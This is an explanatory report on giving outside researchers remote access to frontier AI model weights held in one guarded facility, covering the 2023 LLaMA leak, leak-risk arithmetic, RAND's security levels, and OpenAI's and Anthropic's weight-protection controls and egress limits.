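# Remote access to frontier AI models held in one secure facility

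## Weights, access and possession: the background

In remote access to a frontier AI model, one organization, the host, keeps the model's files in a guarded facility. Outside researchers run their experiments there, over a network or in person, without receiving a copy. "Frontier" means at or near the limit of what any current model can do. An outside research team with funding or approval to work on the model is called a performer, the US research agencies' term for a team they fund.

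### What a copy is worth

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through a network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the network predicts well. RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, singled out the weights for protection because they combine the results of everything expensive about developing a model: the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those expenses. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which the thief may be able to infer from the file.

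A model's weights file stores its parameters, the individual numbers that make up the model. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Mistral's Large 4 is a model of that size, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes. The download is smaller because the model uses a compressed format of roughly four bits per parameter, which is listed in hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026).

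Two terabytes of model weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. An egress limit (a cap on how much data may leave in a given time) of one gigabyte a day would extend that to 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. RAND therefore considers the large size of frontier models helpful to defenders.

Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the owner can no longer control that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version because the model ran on machines it controlled. But OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as a downloadable file, which is downloaded over three million times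 a month, and it cannot roll back those copies. The paper discusses weights that developers release deliberately, but the same limit applies to stolen weights.

Once someone else holds a copy of a model's weights, the developer can neither recall the model nor monitor its use. A company that serves a model from its own machines can check who its customers are and watch for misuse, but it can't see what happens on other people's computers. Filters that screen questions and answers sit outside the model, so the holder of a copy can leave them off. Refusals trained into the weights last a little longer, until someone removes them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples. A patch helps only if the holder installs it. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, including Meta's LLaMA.

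### Access without possession

Possession means having a copy of a model's weights under one's own control, while access means being able to use the model where it is. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT has access to a model but no copy of its weights.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a theory on that gap. A weights file is both information that people can copy and pass on and a tool that they can run on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways while keeping the information. The alternative, publishing some of the information and holding back the rest, works badly for software. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. Users could either do nothing with the model or find substitute code online and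 get full use of it, with no level of access in between. Microsoft also could not have taken the model back later or stopped recipients from passing it on.

Shevlane's working example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers reached through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a model on someone else's machines). An ordinary API does not show a model's internal workings, so Shevlane suggested that a researcher could upload a tool that automates the analysis, and the developer could run it on the model and send back the results. Shevlane also suggested a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code, for developers that could not afford to build such a service, especially academic labs. This central hub would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide which capabilities to open to whom.

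An obvious objection is that this arrangement gives power to whoever holds the models. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies can set the rules of access, and that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. Both points are sound, but they leave the arrangement only as fair as the body in charge, and having a single hub makes it more important to get that body right.

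How deep into the model a performer can reach is a separate matter from who holds the file. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three depths:

- **Black-box access** lets the performer send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. It is enough for testing answers, for instance whether a model gives usable help with a cyberattack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most outside evaluations.
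- **Grey-box access** opens some of the internals. The performer may see the probability the model gave to each possible next token, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Fine-tuning on the performer's own data also belongs at this depth. Evaluators use it to strip out refusals and find out what a model can do at worst.
- **White-box access** opens all of the internals, to read and to change. It includes gradients, which show how a small shift in each weight would change the model's performance. Interpretability researchers, who trace the internal computation behind an answer, work at this depth. They may copy activations from one run into another and watch whether the answer changes.

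The terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" have no standard definitions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs and prompts but not the internals, and defines white-box access as possession of the weights and training records. That definition excludes remote white-box access, in which the user examines a model's internals without possessing its weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that white-box methods can be run either through an interface, while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or on the developer's premises.

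However, deeper access weakens the distinction between access and possession. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's internal dimensions from output probabilities alone, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could let someone reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights. It is less clear how practical such attacks are against a large model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the effect of each depth of access on the risk of theft as an open question.

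### What researchers say they need

Shevlane left open how deep access must be for outside research. Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied this question in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They gathered 66 AI safety papers published since 2020, starting with papers from five organizations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and adding relevant papers that cited them. For each paper, they recorded which model the researchers studied, how they accessed it and what they did with it. They also interviewed 12 researchers. Their scheme divides access into sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background material such as training data or related models of other sizes.

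Of the 37 papers from industry labs, 26 studied a model that the researchers could access internally, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used openly downloadable models and five used an API. Access also varied by subject. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation used only an API, while none of the 25 on interpretability or the 19 on alignment (making models behave as their users intend) did.

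Bucknall and Trager draw four main findings from the papers and interviews. First, limited access stops projects. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often determines what they work on. Second, missing information about a model weakens the conclusions researchers can draw from studying it. One author attributed a model's behavior to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training. Third, basic sampling is enough for much current evaluation, but the interviewees doubted that this would last. Fourth, interpretability research needs the most access. It could become crucial for judging whether models are safe if its methods mature, though opinions on that prospect differed.

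The interviewees also disagreed about whether interpretability research can be done remotely. One said that it needed "everything", including full access to the code, and that nobody could yet provide this through an API. Another thought researchers could map where things happen inside a model without seeing the actual numbers. A more pessimistic colleague replied, in effect, that any such map would reveal the architecture.

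The sampling method favors the big labs, and the sample includes only seven papers on robustness (how well models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs), too few to support much. When the interviews took place, most interpretability work used toy models, so the demand for deep access to the largest models was partly a prediction of what researchers would need. The paper recommends that developers build "research APIs" that show output probabilities, allow fine-tuning, offer families of related models and keep old versions running so that others can repeat an experiment. Researchers who are more trusted would get deeper access, and an independent body might act as an intermediary between researchers and developers.

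### Many teams, one model

A company that wants outside scrutiny can pick a few evaluators and watch them closely, while a public funding agency deliberately spreads its money over many teams. Reuel and colleagues give the usual reasons: developers should not evaluate their own work, they may lack the capacity or incentive to do all the research needed, and including outsiders brings a wider range of people into the research. When the research concerns behavior that only the strongest models show, all those teams need the same model.

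Giving each team a copy of a model's weights increases the number of places they can leak from. Suppose, for illustration, that each team independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking its copy. With twenty teams, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Keeping the weights in a single facility leaves one well-guarded target, but a leak there would expose them just as fully.

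Most university teams would have to use someone else's hardware anyway, since a model of several terabytes needs a cluster of costly processors. Reuel and colleagues describe a wide gap in computing power between companies and everyone else, and suggest building outside access to models into secure public computing clusters. This would address the shortages of both computing power and model access. For sensitive data, they point to OpenSAFELY, a British platform where researchers analyze patient records in place without handling the raw data.

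The basic layout for a model is similar. The performer submits a question for the model, or a program that runs an experiment on it. The performer may have written and debugged the program against a mock version of the system, an approach Bucknall and Trager credit to the organization OpenMined. The host's machines then run the program beside the weights, where it can reach whatever internals the performer has permission to use. Software or a person checks the result for size and content, and whatever passes leaves the facility and goes to the performer.

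Checking that an export doesn't contain a model's weights is hard because some legitimate exports can be as large as the weights. A test score takes up a few bytes and could hardly conceal a model, but interpretability data can be enormous. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes apiece, saving them all takes 2 megabytes per token. A million tokens, the length of several novels, would fill 2 terabytes, the same size as the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. An egress limit tight enough to stop theft of the weights would also block this export, so the performer would have to do the analysis inside the facility and take out only a summary.

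People often call the guarded space an enclave, a word with three meanings in this field. A research enclave is an institution's locked-down computing environment, where approved people analyze material they may not take away. A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. A research enclave can run on ordinary servers that have no hardware enclaves. The Weight Enclave is the isolated zone where systems handle the weights directly, a term from a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's five Security Levels for weights.

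Any such arrangement trades leakage risk against research friction. Leakage risk is the chance that the weights get out, or that enough gets out to build a substitute. A performer might build one by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, can leak even if no file does. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them.

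Research friction is the delay, the cost and the lost experiments that security imposes on performers. Delay is the easiest to see. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week with each model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Lost experiments are harder to count because nobody publishes them, though Bucknall and Trager's interviews offer rare examples of abandoned projects. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, list delayed safety research among the downsides of overly tight access, and suggest that the delay may do most harm early on, while models are still fairly safe to learn from.

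## Sending copies to approved researchers: Meta's LLaMA in 2023

In February 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, offered a new language model to researchers around the world. It vetted applicants and sent the files to those it approved, but a week later anybody could download them.

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, which held back work on bias, toxicity and false statements. Meta argued that a smaller model trained on more text would be cheaper to study. It reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on many benchmarks.

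### The vetting and the leak

Applicants filled in a form linked in the research paper. Meta considered academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, and decided case by case. The license allowed only noncommercial research. Successful applicants got a link to download the complete weights. Meta did all its checking before the download and had only the license to rely on afterwards.

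On Friday, March 3, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

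The best account of where the files came from is by Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread them and posted the transcript of an interview under the name shawwn (2023). Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the pieces that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link that Meta had sent to an approved recipient, which the leaker had apparently included by mistake. The link still worked and delivered the files straight from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 236 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes to download at that speed.

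### What Meta could do afterwards

Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then copied the files to a storage service that charges nothing for outgoing data. Ninety minutes later his download script pointed to the new location, and he assumed that thousands of people used it. Meta could not take back any of the copies that people had downloaded.

Meta may have been able to identify the leaker, but doing so would not have recovered the files. Presser guessed that Meta generated a separate link for each recipient and could look up the one in the torrent. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the origin of the leak.

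Meta also turned to copyright law. On March 20 a contractor sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which named Presser's repository. GitHub applied it to that repository and all its copies, 403 in total. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the head of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, warned users against uploading the weights. These steps made the files harder to find by chance but did not affect the torrents, which have no host to receive a notice.

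The license terms were no more effective. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions later allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open models, a use the license forbade. The license restrained only careful users. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, draws this contrast with the example of a Stanford team that built a variant called Alpaca and then held back its weights while it talked to Meta. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model had ended up in the worst position of all, still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

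Meta said it would continue releasing its tools to approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters. Anyone could download its later Llama models.

### The senators' questions

On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (US Senate, 2023), they called the leak predictable and gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, what safeguards it had set up to keep the files from spreading, and what it had done since the leak to track the copies.

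In their fifth question, they asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API or letting researchers run it in a restricted "sandbox" on Meta's systems. They also asked when Meta thought full access was necessary despite the risk. A sandbox could have allowed interpretability work, which an ordinary API would have ruled out.

The senators conceded that having the full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily support. Open-source advocates still took the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat. Zuckerberg declined to comment, and Meta restated its commitment to open science.

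### A second leak, from a customer

In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unexplained model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that it used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat and The Decoder reported. Mistral had built the model quickly from Meta's Llama 2 so that a few selected customers could start work.

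The leaked copy was a compressed version with a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognize its file. The watermark did not stop anyone from using the model. Mensch called it an old model and did not demand its removal, but commented that the poster might consider giving credit.

Neither leak required a break-in. Mistral had chosen its customer but not every employee who could reach the file. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes the LLaMA leak as "accidental exposure", a category for errors without an adversary. That fits Meta's part in the leak, but if Presser is right about the link, an approved recipient leaked the files on purpose, and better file handling by honest recipients would not have helped.

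### Counting the custodians

Sending out copies of a model's weights can greatly increase the chance of a leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of leaking its own copy. It sends copies to fifty approved researchers, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking theirs, and all these failures are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 41%, compared with 2% if the developer had sent no copies.

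Suppose the fifty performers instead log in remotely to the developer's facility. Each still has a 1% chance of being compromised, through a dishonest member or a stolen password. But this gives the thief only a login, which they must then use to get the weights. If that succeeds one time in twenty, each performer adds a 0.05% chance of theft, and the total chance falls to about 4.4%.

The developer may not want fifty outside teams in its own facility, or a funding agency may prefer a host that it controls. Either case requires a second copy in a second facility. If that facility also has a 2% yearly risk, the total risk is about 6.3%.

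| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Calculation | Yearly chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.02 | 2% |
| Fifty performers with copies | 1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁵⁰ | 41% |
| Fifty remote users at the developer's facility | 1 − 0.98 × 0.9995⁵⁰ | 4.4% |
| Fifty remote users at a second host | 1 − 0.98² × 0.9995⁵⁰ | 6.3% |

The second host's own yearly risk could be far higher than this, and using it would still be safer than handing out copies. The two are equally safe only when that risk reaches 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ / 0.9995⁵⁰, or about 38%.

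A 1% annual chance of a leak per performer may be too low, given that LLaMA leaked in its first week. At that rate, fifty performers would have only about a 1% chance of leaking anything that soon. Meta may have had many more than fifty recipients, less reliable ones, or bad luck. One leak isn't enough to tell which, especially since releases that leak get more attention than those that don't. Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models in the same way, and Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

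Performers that use the same software are not fully independent, because they can fail together. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which thieves stole access tokens for a chatbot called Drift and used them to take large amounts of data from the Salesforce accounts of many organizations that used it.

Shared failures make handing out copies look better in this calculation. In the extreme case, all fifty performers are breached together in one year out of a hundred and never separately. The chance of a leak is then only about 3%, because there is one chance of a breach instead of fifty separate ones. With remote access, the same event gives the thief fifty logins to try. If each has its own one-in-twenty chance of success, at least one works 92% of the time, and the total chance of a leak is 2.9%, which leaves remote access with almost no advantage.

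Real performers fall somewhere between these extremes. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks each seem to have come from one person's decision, and such decisions are close to independent. The risks are not independent when a state attacks software that every university uses, so the 41% is a better guide to leaks by individuals than to espionage.

Attackers have reason to put more effort into a central store than into any one laboratory, and they can spend years on it because they know where everything is. However, the developer keeps its own copy under every arrangement, so its facility was already worth attacking. Remote access there would be as risky as handing out copies only if the extra attention raised the facility's yearly risk from 2% to about 39%.

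The objection is stronger against a shared hub of the kind Shevlane proposed, which would hold many developers' models. One break-in could take all of them, yet the calculation would count it as a single theft. Even without a theft, if the hub broke down or changed its rules, fifty teams would have to stop work at once, with no copies to fall back on.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that one stolen login in twenty leads to the weights, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. With the developer as host, the total is 2.5% if the figure is one in a hundred, 11% if it is one in five, and 24% if it is one in two. If every stolen login led to the weights, the total would be back at 41%, and remote access would bring no benefit.

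The right figure surely differs between performers, because someone who runs their own code beside the weights is much better placed to steal them than someone who can only send prompts. For those running their own code, a lot depends on barriers such as limits on outgoing data. Hurel and colleagues warn that even access that looks low-risk can help an attacker do something more serious. The calculation also covers only theft of the complete weights, but a remote user could extract value in other ways, such as distillation.

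### The case for handing out copies

Those who favor open release, where anyone may download the weights, object that such a calculation counts the harm from a leak but leaves out the benefits to research. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that copies let outsiders repeat experiments and check a developer's claims about its model's abilities and safety. Outsiders can also do interpretability work that an API does not support, and attack the model with the same tools that real attackers would use. Tse and colleagues come from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open models itself, so they have a stake in the argument. They also admit that nobody can reproduce the training without the training data and code.

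Researchers with their own copy of a model can run experiments that no host would approve, because they don't need permission. They may want to remove the model's safeguards to measure how it behaves without them, or test a safety claim that the host has advertised. A host can refuse such requests, or take so long that its answer no longer matters. Hurel and colleagues, who studied only closed models, found that developers' caution has already limited where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests. An independent host with published rules would be less likely to veto research to protect the developer's reputation, but it would probably still refuse the most dangerous experiments, some of which are worth doing.

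In August 2026 Zuckerberg made a broader argument, writing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). That day Meta released a family of small open models, distilled from a larger model that it kept private. It also said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) accept most of these benefits but would limit them to weaker models. They argue that the developer of a frontier model must keep the power to cut off a user or retire the model. They cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues reply that altering the largest models takes far more computing power and skill, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced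 groups. Hostile states have those resources, so this reply does little to address concerns about them.

The two sides disagree mostly about how much harm a particular model could do if anyone could use it. The early evidence on LLaMA favored openness. One security researcher predicted a flood of personalized spam, but researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in a blog post quoted by The Verge that there seemed to be no documented cases of the malicious use that people had long warned about. However, LLaMA was a raw model that needed further training before it could hold a conversation, so its record is weak evidence about the risks of a 2026 frontier model.

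Neither position gives much support to what Meta tried in 2023. Vetting needlessly delays researchers when a model is safe for everyone to have, and distributing fifty copies is a poor way to contain a model that isn't. Sending copies to vetted researchers makes sense between these extremes, for a model whose leak would be harmful but tolerable and whose study requires experiments that no host can support.

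## Research platforms inside frontier AI companies

AI companies face a version of Meta's problem internally. Many of their researchers need to experiment on the newest model, but few need a copy of its weights. The companies therefore keep the weights on guarded servers, where employees run their experiments. Employees are easier to vet, monitor and dismiss than outside performers would be, but giving either group access requires much the same systems.

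### RAND's advice

Much of the advice on protecting a model's weights goes back to RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are routine, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others are mostly limited to states, such as picking up a computer's stray electromagnetic signals or seizing the site with soldiers. The list also includes stealing less secure spare copies and exploiting access that the organization approved.

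The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably feasible only for state-backed groups. RAND then defined five Security Levels, each of which should stop one class of attacker and everyone weaker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds to protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access controls and logs |
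| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with every copy regulated |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use only through a restricted interface; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output rate built into hardware; hardware enclaves |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

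At SL2, a company gathers the copies of its model weights onto a small number of monitored servers. RAND considers this a precondition for many other protections, because a company can't protect copies it has lost track of. At SL3, the company lets fewer people access the weights, and they must do so through software that offers only simple operations and makes copying difficult. RAND considers this practical because most work that uses the weights doesn't require unrestricted access to read them. For example, a researcher who wants a model's answers to a thousand questions, or its activations in one layer, only needs a program that runs the model and returns those results.

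The experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted that a company could not secure the weights without cutting the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggested that a more restrictive interface would ease the conflict, which seems right. In the earlier calculation with fifty remote users, the result depended mostly on how often one stolen login leads to the weights, and a good interface makes that rarer without removing anyone's access. It does less to stop the people who maintain it, so their number still has to be small.

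Companies do not publish which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well behind. Thiergart has relevant knowledge as co-lead of a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that is working toward SL5. But the estimate is informal, and the group has an interest in showing that more work is needed. Thiergart also mentioned that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. By RAND's definition, a company that allows this has not reached SL2.

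### OpenAI's research environment

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes how the company protects the supercomputers its researchers use, which run in Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI expected the details to change.

Researchers log in through Microsoft's identity service, which rates the risk of each login and flags unusual ones. They then connect to the research environment over an encrypted connection. Software called Kubernetes distributes their jobs across the machines. Its rules give each job only the permissions it needs and restrict its network connections. Some riskier jobs run inside gVisor, a program that adds another barrier between a job and the machine it runs on.

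None of this entitles the researcher to open the storage that contains the weights, which requires a separate request through an internal service called AccessManager. More than one person must approve the request, and the permission expires after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest suitable roles to people making requests, so that they would not rely on broad roles that grant more access than they need. Several people must also approve changes to the code that configures the infrastructure, because an engineer might otherwise get around the other controls by rewriting them.

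The network blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list. OpenAI keeps the list short by connecting to cloud services privately rather than over the internet. It also runs detection systems but keeps their details secret.

An approved list controls where data can go, but OpenAI did not mention any limit on how much can be sent. If a thief could open an account with a service on the list, they could quickly send the weights there, and the company would depend on its detection systems to notice.

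### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic does limit the amount. It announced the limit in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution because it had not established whether Opus 4 was that dangerous.

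Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls and describes the main ones. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Employees' computers block unapproved software. Every change to the most sensitive code must be cryptographically signed, and some changes need additional reviews. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the standard anticipated.

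By February 2026, Anthropic had also listed controls that make a stolen login less useful. Privileged accounts must log in again every hour. Only company-managed devices can connect to systems containing the weights, and sensitive operations fail when requested from an unapproved network location, even with valid credentials. Other rules prevent anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the protected area. Anthropic repeated the list in April for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The same ten controls appear in its August risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security aspects.

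Anthropic says its ASL-3 controls should stop criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders. They do not cover states that target the company specifically, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes anyone who runs their own code on the machines that hold the model. RAND's SL3 has a similar name but makes no such exception for insiders. If a host adopted ASL-3 and then let fifty outside teams run code beside the weights, the standard would not cover a dishonest member of any of those teams.

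Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists candidate security projects from February 2026, including a trial in which all work with its models would go through APIs. Even staff doing training and internal research would no longer handle raw weights. The trial would have shown whether RAND's advice on interfaces can work throughout a frontier company. By April, Anthropic had picked two other projects.

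### What an egress limit stops

Because the weights are much larger than most things researchers need to take out of a facility, an egress limit can slow their theft without holding up most research. If copying the weights takes weeks, the company has that long to notice. Encrypting or disguising the weights does not get them out any faster, because the limit applies even to data that nobody can identify. Anthropic found that setting up the limit also helped it detect and respond to intrusions, because it had to work out what data was leaving its systems.

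A 2-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy out at 1 megabyte per second, or 6.3 years at 10 kilobytes per second. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, so only the slower rate offers much protection against the best attackers. They could easily wait 23 days, but the model would probably be obsolete after 6.3 years.

A thief can cut these times to about 6 days and 1.6 years by compressing the weights from 16 bits per parameter to four, with some loss of quality. Using many outlets at once can save even more time. If fifty performers each have an allowance of 10 kilobytes per second, someone who controlled all fifty accounts could remove the uncompressed file in 46 days. The host can prevent this by applying the limit to the whole facility, but each performer's share is then only 200 bytes per second, or about 17 megabytes a day.

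The limit of 17 megabytes a day allows more than four million tokens of text, at roughly four bytes per token, so a performer who only studies a model's answers would rarely reach it.

### What an egress limit forbids

Interpretability researchers would immediately notice the export limit of 17 megabytes a day because, as the earlier example showed, raw activations can take up as much space as the weights. A model with 100 layers, each producing 12,288 two-byte numbers per token, generates 100 × 12,288 × 2 bytes of activations, or about 2.5 megabytes per token and 2.5 terabytes per million tokens. Under the limit, a performer could export the raw activations for about seven tokens a day, or about five words.

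Condensed results are far smaller than raw activations. A linear probe, for example, is a common, simple classifier that tests for one property in a layer's activations, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. It stores about one number for each of the layer's 12,288 outputs, so a hundred probes, one per layer, take up about as much space as the raw activations for one token, even if researchers trained them on millions of tokens.

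Other tools are harder to export. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break activations down into many features, which are often easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder with a million features for a single layer of this model would have two tables of a million by 12,288 numbers, or about 49 gigabytes in total.

| Export | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 10 kB per second |
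|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 2 TB | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| All layer outputs for a million tokens | 2.5 TB | 28 days | 7.8 years |
| A sparse autoencoder with a million features, for one layer | 49 GB | 14 hours | 57 days |
| One layer's output for the last token of 10,000 prompts | 246 MB | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| A million tokens of text | 4 MB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| A hundred linear probes | 2.5 MB | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes |

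Doing the analysis inside the facility avoids these exports, but the host must then provide storage and computing power for the analysis as well as for the model. It also slows exploratory work. If a researcher has a new idea a month later and the host has not kept the activations, the researcher must pay to produce them again.

Some results cannot leave the facility. A fully fine-tuned version of the model is as large as the original and at least as sensitive, so the performer must study it there. Anyone who wants to check the work needs access to the same facility.

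RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. Judging by the numbers, one reason may be that a limit that hardly affects someone testing a model's answers can badly hamper someone studying its activations.

Anthropic does not give its own rate in any of these documents. In 2025 it called the controls preliminary and expected to reach a rate low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. In February 2026 it claimed only that the controls made theft slower and easier to detect. A company that sells access to its model also has to let answers out to customers. At an illustrative rate of a million tokens per second, the answers alone would come to 4 megabytes per second. A thief who could hide a 2-terabyte file in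 that traffic could take it out in six days. A facility used only for research could set a much lower limit.

How a company enforces its limit also matters. Anthropic describes network-level restrictions, which an intruder with enough control of the network might be able to lift. RAND calls for limits built into hardware from SL4 upward, and the SL5 draft standard is stricter. No network limit stops someone from walking out with a drive, so the facility also needs guards and searches.

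### Lost productivity

Companies have published very little about how much these safeguards slow their researchers down. OpenAI wrote that researchers need enough access to be productive, and that exceptions to the rules are sometimes vital, with other protections to compensate. Anthropic said that its stricter rules for code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes, but those rules are only one of the controls. Neither company gave figures.

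RAND warned that SL4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would disrupt work and collaboration. Thiergart said that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Moving the engineers to remote data centers would be extremely hard because none of them want to go.

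Anthropic set out to measure the cost with a small mock research environment, one of two projects it picked in April 2026. The environment would have isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 to concentrate on more general security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

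According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), by October the company had built prototypes, with most of the physical security left out, and was running workloads in them to test the loss of productivity. The update does not give the size of that loss, which is the figure that planners of a shared facility would most want. Anthropic plans to run inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, in isolated environments soon. Inference is probably the easiest work to isolate because it repeats a few fixed operations. But performers would want to do research, which changes from week to week and is harder to fit behind a fixed interface.

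### Outside checks

Outsiders have published little evidence on whether the companies follow their own rules. OpenAI hired a security consultancy to attack its research environment but did not publish the results. Anthropic holds several general security certifications, and auditors who reviewed its early ASL-3 design suggested important improvements. In May 2025, the company listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as further work, so at least some people or systems were exempt when the ASL-3 standard took effect.

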